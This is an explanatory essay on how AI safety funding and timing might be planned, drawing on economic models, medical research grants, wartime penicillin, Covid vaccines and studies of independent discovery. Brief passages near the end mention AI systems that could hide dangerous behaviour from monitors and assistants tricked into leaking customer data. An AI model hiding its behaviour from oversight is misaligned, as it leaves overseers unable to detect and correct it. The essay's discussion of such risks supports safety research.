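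The best launch date also depends on a person's age and health. Old and ill people have less time to wait and more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people do. In Bostrom's analysis, giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier date. If medicine greatly reduced death rates without AGI, people with a low discount rate would be willing to wait much longer.

Bostrom does not present any of this as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or to the military. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.

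### Acting on what people learn

A planner doesn't have to choose a launch date in advance. In another version of Bostrom's model, the risk of the finished system is unknown, and seven levels from 1 to 99 per cent are equally likely at first. Researchers run a new test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20 per cent risk fails a test 20 per cent of the time, so researchers can identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This policy is better than any fixed delay if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

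Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how a regulator should control a firm when both are still learning whether a technology is dangerous. They can learn by doing, which means scaling the technology up and seeing what happens, but this is risky because the scaling is irreversible. They can also learn by waiting, which delays the benefits.

The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by setting a speed limit that changes as new information arrives. The limit is the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm can go more slowly if it privately learns something alarming, but it cannot go faster. Among policies with this guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would always have reason to keep to later.

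In the main model, the technology is either dangerous or beneficial from the start, and the planner only learns which over time. A short extension allows a dangerous technology to become safe at a random date, for example because safety researchers find a solution. This resembles the backstop in the oil models, except that the yearly chance of finding a solution can fall as the technology grows, because larger-scale harms are harder to prevent. If that chance were 20 per cent at a small scale and 5 per cent at a large one, the average wait for safety would be five years if developers stopped at the small scale and 20 years if they stopped at the large one. A speed limit would then give researchers more time and keep the problem easier to solve.

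Bostrom's burst of progress implies the opposite, at least for a while, since in his account researchers learn fastest once they have the most capable system. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not estimate the rate, and their result about speed limits does not depend on its exact value. But the regulator would need an estimate to set the limit.

### How much money to spend, and when

Charles Jones (2025) asks how much society should spend to reduce the risk from AI. The amount depends on how much people value a reduction in risk and on how much the spending reduces it. If people would give up 20 per cent of a year's income to avoid a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, spending 1 per cent of income is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by at least 0.05 percentage points. People who also care about future generations would accept a smaller reduction. But if extra money has no effect on safety, the spending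 can't be justified, however highly people value human life. According to Gan, Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

A funder with a fixed sum also has to decide when to spend it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave reasons both for working early and for waiting. People who work later know more about the danger, so they are less likely to waste effort on the wrong problem. Earlier work can change the direction of a field before it becomes hard to change, and it can train or attract others who will do more later. This suggests building up the field first and leaving problems that depend on the details of future systems until those details are known.

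In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled when a funder should spend its budget. They concluded that funders should probably be spending more than they were at the time. The expected date of AI strongly affects whether it is better to wait. Money invested at 5 per cent a year grows by 63 per cent in ten years, so waiting is better if a unit of spending will then do at least 61 per cent as much good as it does now. If there is a 30 per cent chance that dangerous AI arrives in that time and makes the money useless, the threshold rises to 88 per cent.

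## Studies of what research funding did in other fields

Nobody has measured how much progress a safety grant produces, so Gan had to infer his figure for safety productivity from a scenario. Economists have measured what research funding achieved in other fields, especially American medicine. Sampat explains in *Taking Stock*, a review of this work, that records in that field let researchers trace grants to scientific papers, papers to patents, and patents to drugs.

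Simply comparing funded scientists with unfunded ones would be misleading, because funders try to choose the best, who might have done nearly as well without the money. The more convincing studies use cases where money reached some researchers and not others for reasons unrelated to the promise of their work.

### The price of changing subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. It also issues targeted calls, which set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how willing scientists are to change research topics for funding.

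NIH staff told him that they use the calls partly to fund areas where the agency has no active grants. Members of Congress also press for research on particular diseases. The calls therefore often cover work that scientists had not been pursuing, much as a safety funder's calls would.

Myers measured how closely the language of each funding call matched a scientist's earlier papers, and found that scientists mostly applied to calls close to what they already did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile, while the amount of money on offer mattered much less. Myers also allowed for competition, because a larger sum attracts more rivals, which deters some applicants and would make scientists look less responsive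 to money than they are.

From these choices, Myers estimated how much more funding it would take for scientists to choose a less similar project. An appendix gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next would be very similar work, while a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation less similar. The scientist would choose the HIV-related project only if its expected funding were about four times as large. The abstract of a 2018 draft, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the difference at an extra $1 million a year.

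In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers gave another version of the estimate, in which a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change subject by 30 per cent. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. These sums are the amounts that would make an unfamiliar project as attractive as a familiar one, inferred from how scientists responded to the calls, and nobody was paid them to change subject. Changing subject is hard partly because single pieces of laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000, and partly because scientists lose the benefit of years of specialised training.

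Myers estimated the grants' effects by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, so he suggested that a lasting change might take much larger sums. In his later lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2023), he answers "yes" to whether changes of direction persist. The two statements are compatible if he counts several years as persistent, but the slides give no duration.

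A funder who expects dangerous AI within five years has little reason to worry that the effect of funding fades after that. A funder planning for twenty years would have to keep paying, or create jobs and institutions that keep people in the field.

Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. Funding the few good scientists who are already close to a topic can be worthwhile even if moving a typical scientist to it is expensive. Choosing them is hard, though. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) describes growing evidence that investment in science pays off on average, but says that each researcher's productivity remains hard to estimate.

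Myers also said he knew of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its subject. Funders nearly always pay for results in the new subject and leave scientists to make the switch without support. Young researchers have less to give up by changing subjects. Sampat reports that NIH fellowships for recent PhD graduates increased their publications and their chance of remaining active in research.

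### What medical research money produced

Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private Sector Patenting*, studied whether NIH money led companies to invent more. (Sampat was a coauthor, so his review is not an independent check.) They divided research into areas defined by a disease, a scientific field and a year, such as the genetics of Alzheimer's disease in a single year. Reviewers score each NIH application, but the agency funds applications by rank, so an application with a given score can win or lose depending on its competition. As a result, some areas received extra money for reasons that had little to do with their promise.

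Azoulay and his colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents. They counted patents that built on work in that area, even if the NIH had not paid for the paper the patent cited. About half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. According to Myers's slides, firms did not patent less in other areas to make room for this work.

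More early-stage inventions may not lead to more treatments. Sampat describes a study by Margaret Blume-Kohout (2012), who compared NIH funding with clinical trials across 67 groups of diseases. Where funding was higher, more drugs later entered the first stage of human trials, but she found no robust effect on trials in the last stage before approval. Her evidence is weaker than Azoulay's because a disease where research looks promising may attract public and private money at the same time.

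A 2025 study by Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Sampat traced drugs back to the research cited in their patents. They identified grants that the NIH would not have made if its budget had been 40 per cent smaller, the cut proposed for 2026. Of the drugs they examined that were approved between 2000 and 2023, 51.4 per cent had a patent citing at least one publication from such a grant. For about 12 per cent of the drugs, at least a quarter of the cited publications came from these grants.

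A patent can cite a paper that its inventors could have done without, and another group might have published the same result a little later. Citations don't show whether a drug would have arrived a month late or never without the cited paper, so we can't conclude from them that half of the drugs would not exist.

The terms of a grant may matter as well as its size. Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with similar scientists on NIH grants. The institute supports people instead of projects, waits longer before reviewing them and lets them change course. Its scientists produced more novel and highly cited papers, but also more flops. If one success would solve a safety problem, a funder should accept many flops to make that success more likely. However, the scientists were not randomly assigned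 to the two funders, and the institute may have picked people who would have taken more risks anyway.

### Results that appear somewhere else

Myers and Lauren Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly-Funded R&D*, studied a programme closer to engineering. The US Department of Energy gives small firms research grants of $150,000 to $1 million, usually on topics that the department chooses. Some states add 25 to 100 per cent to any award that a local firm wins, and the number of states doing this grew from six in 2006 to 16 in 2017. Technologies pursued by firms in those states therefore received extra money, which Myers and Lanahan assume was unrelated to the technologies' prospects.

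Each extra $1 million in grants produced about 2.9 more patents worldwide. The firms that received the grants produced only 0.75 of these, and other inventors, many of them abroad, produced the rest. Nearly two thirds of the extra patents were in technology areas that matched the department's topic only moderately or poorly. Tracing the money through citations would have missed about half of the effect on other inventors.

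Most of these spillovers are welcome in clean energy. In AI safety, they could include results that raise capability, and a funder who looked only at grantees' publications would miss them. We can't estimate the size of this effect from patent counts, because the energy study didn't classify inventions as protective or dangerous. But the spillovers are a reason to doubt that a grant's effects will stay within the subject named in the application.

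### Prices, markets and slow trials

Governments can also make a protective technology more profitable and let firms decide what research to do. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) compared US patents from 1970 to 1994 with energy prices. Higher prices led to more patents on energy-saving technology, with over half the response coming within about five years. The quality of existing knowledge also had a strong effect, so high prices achieved more where inventors had useful work to build on.

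Popp studied a single country, where many other things changed along with prices. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) compared car makers that faced different fuel prices because they sold in different countries. Firms facing higher prices patented more clean technology, such as electric and hybrid engines, and less technology for conventional engines. But firms with a long record in conventional engines tended to continue with them, much as Myers found that individual scientists were reluctant to change subject.

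*Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* criticizes promises by governments or foundations to buy a vaccine if somebody develops it. It relies on Amy Finkelstein's study of earlier policies that had made vaccines more profitable. According to the critique, only large firms responded, and they did so by testing vaccines they had already discovered. The industry spent about 6 cents more a year on research and development for each permanent extra dollar of expected annual revenue. The critique also says that GlaxoSmithKline had shelved a malaria vaccine candidate for 15 years, and that direct funding for trials, not the promise of a market, got the company to test it.

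The time needed to prove that a treatment works can also distort what firms study. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, 2015) examined this in cancer research. Trials that measure survival take much longer when the cancer is at an early stage. Firms usually apply for a patent before the trial, so a longer trial leaves them fewer years to sell the drug under patent. Firms ran far fewer trials on early-stage cancer and prevention than on advanced cancer.

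This could simply mean that early-stage treatments are less promising. But in blood cancers, where regulators often accept measurements such as blood counts that are available long before survival data, Budish and his colleagues did not find the same bias against patients with longer survival. (*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* reports many company trials for breast and prostate cancer, which have high survival rates, and treats this as evidence against such a bias. But those cancers are also common and have large markets, so the number of trials alone can't show whether the bias exists.) The blood cancer result is the most relevant of these findings to the question of timing, because it suggests that a reliable early measure of success can change which research gets done.

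### Penicillin and wartime medicine

During the Second World War, the US government directly tried to speed up the development of medical technology. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) studies its Committee on Medical Research, which funded a wide range of work, including penicillin, malaria drugs, vaccines and the treatment of wounds. The programme cost about as much as four hours of American military operations. Military needs determined its priorities, and expert committees graded the proposals. Staff then circulated progress reports, brought researchers together and stopped projects that were no longer useful.

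The urgency left little time for new basic science. In *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (2021), Gross and Sampat say that the wider wartime research agency mostly had to take the science as given. Alexander Fleming had noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1928, and researchers at Oxford had tried it on patients by 1941, but nobody had a way to make enough of it. The methods available at the start of the war could not produce enough to treat one patient, but by the end of the war there was enough for all Allied troops and for civilians.

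The committee helped persuade companies to take part, passed information between them and a government laboratory, and settled disputes. It paid for clinical trials once there was enough penicillin to test, then worked with the War Production Board to expand manufacture. Most of the wartime gain so came from production and testing. Chemists also made a large effort during the war to synthesise penicillin, which would have avoided growing it in mould, but they failed. John Sheehan achieved the first complete synthesis in 1957. Government funding sped up the work that needed better fermentation, but couldn't produce the chemistry needed for synthesis in time.

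The programme's overall wartime record was mixed, according to Gross and Sampat, but its later effects were large. They used papers published from 1930 to 1970 to compare research subjects the committee had supported with those it had not. Supported subjects that had barely existed before 1940, such as antibiotics, grew fastest. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* reports that decades later the effect was still about 60 per cent for new subjects and just below 20 per cent for established ones. Drug categories in which the committee had been active also produced more new drugs in the 1950s and 1960s.

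These effects lasted much longer than those of the small NIH calls that Myers studied. Gross and Sampat attribute this to what the programme left behind, including research tools, skills, ways of making drugs and links between universities and companies. After the war, the NIH also took on 46 of the committee's contracts, and its annual budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $81.1 million in 1955. Some of the later growth in the supported subjects may therefore have come from continued funding rather than the original programme.

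Speed also had drawbacks. Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the new NIH grants programme, wrote in 1946 that wartime researchers had often sacrificed fundamental work and left promising side leads unexplored. A safety programme that puts everyone on the most urgent problem could likewise delay an insight it will need later.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known recent case of a protective technology that governments deliberately hurried. The dates for the vaccine Moderna developed with the NIH show how long each stage took.

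| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Researchers publish the genome of the virus |
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH settle on the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 27 July | A trial with about 30,000 volunteers begins |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise emergency use |

The design took two days out of 342. Scientists could work this fast because they had learned, from years of studying related coronaviruses, which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Other researchers had already worked out how to modify messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, so that it provoked less inflammation, and how to deliver it into cells inside tiny particles of fat.

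Testing and manufacture took up almost all of the remaining time. Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Gross and Sampat describe a similar gamble in the wartime atomic project, which built several kinds of uranium enrichment plant before anyone knew which would succeed. Paying for several options at once wastes money if most fail, but it avoids waiting for one result before starting the next stage.

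The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, took about four years, which was about three years longer than the COVID-19 vaccines took. That difference doesn't show how much time Operation Warp Speed saved, because companies had strong reasons to hurry without it, and the pandemic itself sped up trials because so many volunteers were exposed to the virus. Nobody can observe when the same vaccines would have arrived with less public money.

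By 2020, researchers had been looking for an HIV vaccine for more than 35 years, with substantial funding, but had not produced one that regulators would license. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells, so a method that worked well against a coronavirus was not enough. The difference in results between the two vaccine efforts came much less from money than from what scientists already knew how to do.

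### Papers and patents are not dates

The studies of grants and prices mostly count papers, patents or clinical trials, or measure how far research moved towards a chosen topic. Hardly any estimate how much earlier a particular discovery came because of the money. The date when another group later made the same discovery gives only a rough idea of when it would have come otherwise.

More papers do not necessarily lead to an earlier discovery. Suppose researchers expect to find a safety technique in ten years, and new funding increases the number of papers in the field by 25 per cent. If the chance of finding the technique in any given year also rises by 25 per cent, the expected wait falls to eight years. But the technique may depend on a particular mathematical tool. The expected wait then stays at ten years if none of the extra papers supplies that tool, and could fall well below eight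 if one does.

Another problem with patents is that companies file them for useful improvements of every size. Sampat warns that even a new drug does not necessarily improve health. The best studies therefore give good reason to believe that funding increases research and changes its direction, but they provide no estimate of years saved per million dollars that a funder could use in a model.

### What transfers to AI safety

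AI safety is a small field compared with medicine, so each new researcher can add more. But it also has few experienced people to hire or to supervise newcomers, so doubling its budget in a year might mostly raise salaries or attract people who take years to become useful.

Myers's estimate of what it costs to get researchers to change subject should not be applied directly to AI. A machine-learning researcher who moves to safety may keep the same programming tools and most of the same mathematics, whereas a biologist who changes subject may need a new laboratory. But jobs outside safety may pay far more. If a researcher could earn $700,000 a year at an AI company and $250,000 at a nonprofit, for example, matching the company's salary for four years would cost an extra $1.8 million, not including computing power. Some people accept the lower salary because they care about the problem. A funder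 would do better to find them, and others whose work is already close to safety, than to offer everyone the same incentive.

The results of safety funding will also be harder to measure. In Moderna's large trial, researchers could see that the vaccine worked because 185 of the 196 volunteers who had fallen ill with Covid-19 by the main analysis had received the placebo. There is no comparable count for a safety technique meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, and success on today's systems may not carry over to more capable ones. Developers and funders may then favour techniques that give quick, measurable results, as drug companies did in cancer research. Better early measures could correct this, but only if they predict safety in more capable systems. Misleading measures would draw research towards techniques that score well without making those systems safer.

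The wartime and vaccine programmes suggest looking for safety techniques that already work on a small scale but are too expensive, too slow or too poorly tested for general use. If a laboratory had a monitoring method that caught dangerous behaviour in small models, paying several teams to test it on larger ones while engineers built the software to deploy it could plausibly save years. If nobody yet knows how to recognise dangerous behaviour that a system can hide, the same spending would be closer to the search for an HIV vaccine, and a funder should expect much less control over when a working method arrives.

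## The record of independent and repeated discovery

To know how many years a grant would save, a funder needs to know when someone else would have made the same discovery. Studies of grants rarely show this. History gives some indirect evidence, because people working separately have often made the same discovery, and the time between their discoveries suggests how many years the first one saved.

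### Lists of multiple discoveries

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway. They concluded that once the preconditions for an invention exist, someone will inevitably make it.

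Robert Merton, another sociologist, had collected more than 260 cases by 1961. In a later paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. An invention can therefore be possible for years while nobody attempts it. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, as saying that somebody could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars if anyone had been paying attention.

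A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. The 148 cases on the 1922 list might be most of the important discoveries of the period or a tiny fraction of them. Famous inventions are also more likely to be listed, because they attract disputes over who came first. Critics also said the list was imprecise about when two discoveries count as the same one, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

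### How often another team gets there first

To estimate the rate of independent discovery, researchers have to take a whole population of discoveries and count how many had more than one discoverer. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts, including a survey by Hagstrom, a study of proteins by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, 2020), a study of scientific vocabulary by Painter and colleagues, and a study of patent disputes by Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds.

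| Study | Sample | What counts as a multiple discovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom (1974) | 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists who answered a survey in 1966 | Somebody else publishes the scientist's current project first | About 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Separate teams work on closely related proteins at the same time | 2.9% of proteins |
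| Painter and colleagues (2020) | 3,488 lasting new technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | More than one paper introduces the term in the same year | 5.6% of terms |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) | About 6.3 million successful US patent applications | The patent office rules on which of two applicants invented first | 0.02% of applications |

Clancy inferred Hagstrom's figure from the survey, in which 1.2 per cent of scientists said that somebody had already beaten them on their current project. He assumed that they were halfway through on average. The risk adds up over a career, and 63 per cent had been beaten at least once. Clancy thinks the figure for technical terms is too high, because the same author may have written both papers. Patent disputes probably miss many duplicates, since a dispute arises only if both inventors apply and the patent office notices the overlap.

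Michaël Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million papers and found 10,927 pairs of biomedical papers that later authors repeatedly cited side by side for the same point. This count doesn't give a reliable rate of repeated discovery either, because a paper needed at least five citations to qualify, and Clancy could not tell how many papers met the conditions.

The protein study has the best records. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their models in a shared database, which usually keeps them confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had raced to solve the same problem without access to each other's results. Their 2023 draft found that the losing teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, and the 2025 journal version reported that they received 21 per cent fewer citations. So in most of these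 races, the result would soon have been published without the winner. The database doesn't show how long the wait would have been for the 97 per cent of proteins without such a race.

### From a rate to a waiting time

Clancy used these rates to estimate how long it would take somebody else to publish a result if the researcher working on it gave up. He reasoned that if a year-long project carries a 2–3 per cent chance that somebody else publishes first, that chance might stay the same in each later year. There would then be a 54–67 per cent chance that nobody had published the result 20 years later. At 2.5 per cent a year, the average wait would be 40 years.

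That would make almost every scientist look indispensable, but the average rate hides large differences between ideas. If ten of 100 ideas each have a 20 per cent chance of rediscovery each year and the other 90 each have a 0.6 per cent chance, the average is about 2.5 per cent. After 20 years, other people will probably have found all ten of the likelier ideas but only about ten of the other 90. The average is therefore a poor basis for planning for either group.

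Important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy suggests that if an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, only 12 per cent of such ideas would still be missing after 20 years. The 10 per cent is his illustration, not a figure measured in any of the studies. But the calculation supports his view that the most important knowledge would survive the loss of almost any researcher, though many minor ideas would not.

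A crowded search can also produce worse work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2024) models scientists who must choose between improving a project and publishing before a rival does. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them and do them least well. A safety technique that many groups are racing to find might therefore appear early but need more work before anyone can rely on it.

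Rediscovery is hard to observe over longer periods because people usually stop looking for something once they hear that somebody has found it. Clancy estimates from rejected patent applications that inventors reinvent at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions within a decade, but he puts little weight on this figure. Some of the later applicants may have copied the original, and other inventors may have dropped an idea after finding the earlier patent.

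Wars provide a rougher test, because they cut scientists off from each other. During the First World War, the share of citations that went to scientists on the other side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a kind of problem that Soviet mathematicians had worked on a lot. So a large research community can go decades without making a discovery that is within its reach. However, Clancy sees no clear sign that the arrival of Soviet mathematics transformed the quality of American work. The most important results may already have reached American mathematicians, or both sides may have found them independently.

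### Major inventions

Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, found much higher rates. He took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for three kinds of duplication:

- Somebody else described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked.
- Somebody else made a serious attempt to build the invention using a plausible approach.
- Somebody else succeeded or nearly succeeded.

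Potter found at least one of these for 105 inventions, or 55 per cent, and a second success or near-success for 72, or 38 per cent. The rates varied little by type of invention, and he saw no clear change over time. He suspects that his figures exceed Clancy's partly because he considered only important inventions. His definition is also broader, since it does not require the duplicates to come at about the same time.

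Estimating how much one inventor sped up a technology requires knowing how close the next inventor was to a working version. The jet engine and the transistor both count as multiple discoveries, but only the jet engine is evidence that a second inventor was close behind. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each first ran an experimental jet engine in 1937, so losing either man might have delayed the technology by less than a year. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Laboratories filed its own, but he almost certainly could not have made a working one with the materials of his day.

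Potter also had to judge whether the efforts were independent. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed his process for vulcanising rubber after studying a sample made by Charles Goodyear, so Potter did not count him as a second inventor. Hancock's success does not show that anyone would have vulcanised rubber soon without Goodyear.

Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Potter is less worried, since his list includes some of these discoveries, such as electrical induction, and still shows a high rate of duplication. He calls this weak evidence because he did not compare them with inventions that people knew they wanted. There is also a selection problem, since a list of inventions can't include one that everybody missed.

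### Discoveries ahead of their time

Some discoveries seem to have come long before anyone else would have made them. General relativity is a common example. Einstein thought that special relativity (1905) had been ripe for discovery. But general relativity (1915) drew on mathematics that few physicists knew, and the people who came closest to it had been following his work. No one else discovered it independently, so any estimate of how much later it would have come without Einstein is a guess.

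It is easier to measure how far a discovery was ahead of its time when it goes unnoticed at first. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and several botanists arrived at them independently around 1900. He was about 34 years ahead, but hardly anyone used his work before then, so he may have done little to advance genetics. The clearest evidence that a discovery was far ahead of its time tends to come from discoveries that had little effect, because when people adopt a discovery immediately, we can't observe how long it would otherwise have taken.

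A discovery can also go unused because its discoverer hides it or because other scientists don't believe it. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek kept his best methods of making lenses secret, and others didn't have microscopes as powerful for many years. Barbara McClintock found evidence in the 1940s that some genes change position, but most geneticists did not accept it until molecular biologists confirmed it decades later. She could continue because the Carnegie Institution supported her regardless of what her colleagues thought. A funder who wants to support someone like McClintock has to recognise that the majority is wrong, and even then the funding may produce a result that nobody uses in time.

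### Whether discoveries come at a constant rate

Most of the models discussed earlier assume that a discovery has a constant hazard. Kenzi M'Hamdi and Dawoon Jeong (2026) partly test this assumption in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, using about 1.74 million listings of electronic components. They tracked 204 capabilities, such as the sampling rate of a type of converter. For each capability, they found the level that only the best 1 per cent of products reached each year, and recorded the highest such level to date. They counted an advance when this record rose by more than about 26 per cent between observations.

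M'Hamdi and Jeong then measured how much the gaps between advances varied, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. It is 0 if advances come at regular intervals and 1, over a long series, if they come at random at a constant rate. A discovery that needs five random steps of equal average length would have a value of about 0.45. M'Hamdi and Jeong found an average of 0.79, which seems to suggest that advances come a little more regularly than they would by chance.

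But 1 is the wrong comparison for such short series. Only 21 of the 204 capabilities had at least two complete gaps, and those 21 had about three each. With three gaps, a constant hazard gives an average coefficient of about 0.80, or 0.65 if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n instead of n − 1. A value of 0.79 is therefore no evidence of regularity.

M'Hamdi and Jeong tested their result by shuffling the dates of each capability's advances 2,000 times and comparing the real gaps with the shuffled ones, rather than by comparing the result with 1. The difference was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006, against a threshold of 0.0125 for four tests). Since chance alone would give a value of about 0.8 or less, the real gaps were probably more uneven than chance would produce, with advances coming in clusters. In another of their tests, an advance became less likely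 as more time passed since the last one, which also suggests clustering, although that result did not meet the threshold.

M'Hamdi and Jeong later added a stricter comparison, which shuffled dates only within blocks of eight years. The evidence against chance became too weak to pass the threshold (p = 0.032), and the tendency for advances to become less likely with time almost disappeared (p = 0.72). We would expect this if the industry had busy and quiet periods, with a roughly constant hazard within each. The data are too sparse to establish that, and they did not fit a constant-hazard model directly.

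Component catalogues also record products on sale, which may appear years after the laboratory work, and each advance they record improves something that already exists. The first discovery of a safety technique could follow a different pattern. A funder who estimates the hazard rate in a quiet period may get a figure that is much too low for a busy one.

Even with so many records, M'Hamdi and Jeong had trouble predicting the next advance. Adding 20 measures of competition and product variety to a simple forecast based on past advances made it worse. When the larger model's forecasts were between 20 and 30 per cent, averaging 24, an advance followed only about 11 per cent of the time.

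### How crowded the search for AI safety is

One more group working on a problem will usually bring the solution forward by only a short time if many others are already working on it with the same tools, but the gain could be many years if hardly anyone is. AI safety includes both kinds of problem.

Every company that sells an AI assistant wants to stop strangers from tricking it into leaking customers' data. Researchers at these companies study similar systems and read many of the same papers, so if one group finds a good defence, another is probably not far behind. Far fewer people have a commercial reason to study how to check the motives of a system much more capable than any that exists. A grant for that work could do more to speed up discovery, but the result is also more likely to go unused.

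A problem may have few researchers because it is neglected or because it can't be solved yet. By Luckey's account, his headset needed only somebody to pay attention, but Lilienfeld's transistor needed better materials. Another researcher might save years on a neglected problem and almost no time on one that can't be solved yet. So a funder who finds an empty field should ask what a new researcher could do there that was impossible five years ago, and why nobody has done it since.

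More researchers may also join a field. If other people have a constant 3 per cent chance each year of finding a technique, they have an even chance of finding it within 23 years. If their yearly chance starts at 3 per cent but doubles every two years as researchers join and tools improve, they reach an even chance in a little over six years. Work on a neglected safety problem may therefore bring a technique forward by much less time than one would estimate from the present number of researchers.

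A funder could begin by asking safety researchers Hagstrom's question, whether anyone has already published what they are working on now. If the answers implied that someone else publishes first in 30 per cent of one-year projects, the average wait for somebody else's result would be about three years, assuming a constant rate. At 3 per cent, it would be about 33 years. The funder should break the answers down by problem, because an average for the whole field could again hide a few crowded problems among many that almost nobody is working on.

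## What AI funders and developers have tried

To judge what another grant would add, a funder needs to know how much safety research already exists and how fast developers are improving capabilities. Both are hard to measure because companies do much of the work in private and a single experiment can advance both safety and capabilities.

### People, money and compute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures in September 2026 on how much of its AI research compute went to safety. The share was about 6 per cent in a sample week in July, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and 12 per cent for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. But Gan points out that the company relied on best-effort labels,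 and one week may not be typical.

What counts as safety work also matters. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same 6 to 12 per cent as going to safety monitoring, which usually means watching what models do while they run. Monitoring can use a lot of compute. At OpenAI, it adds about 20 per cent to the compute for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company that counted monitoring as safety research could report a much higher share without doing more research.

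Anthropic's accounts, filed in October before it sold shares to the public, allow a rough dollar estimate of its compute spending on safety research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. If 6 per cent of that $5.93 billion went to safety research, safety received about $14 million a week and the rest of the category more than $200 million. Safety research would then have received about 4 per cent of all Anthropic's compute spending, close to the 5 per cent that Gan assumes in his models.

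A year earlier, the same category had cost at least $1.2 billion over six months. If safety made up the same share of that spending, spending on safety compute grew fivefold in a year, but so did the gap between it and the rest of the category. A growing safety budget is therefore poor evidence that safety research is catching up.

Gan also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. These estimates do not separate safety research from capability research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications by topic. Companies have good reason to publish safety results and keep capability results secret, so safety's share of publications probably exceeds its share of research effort.

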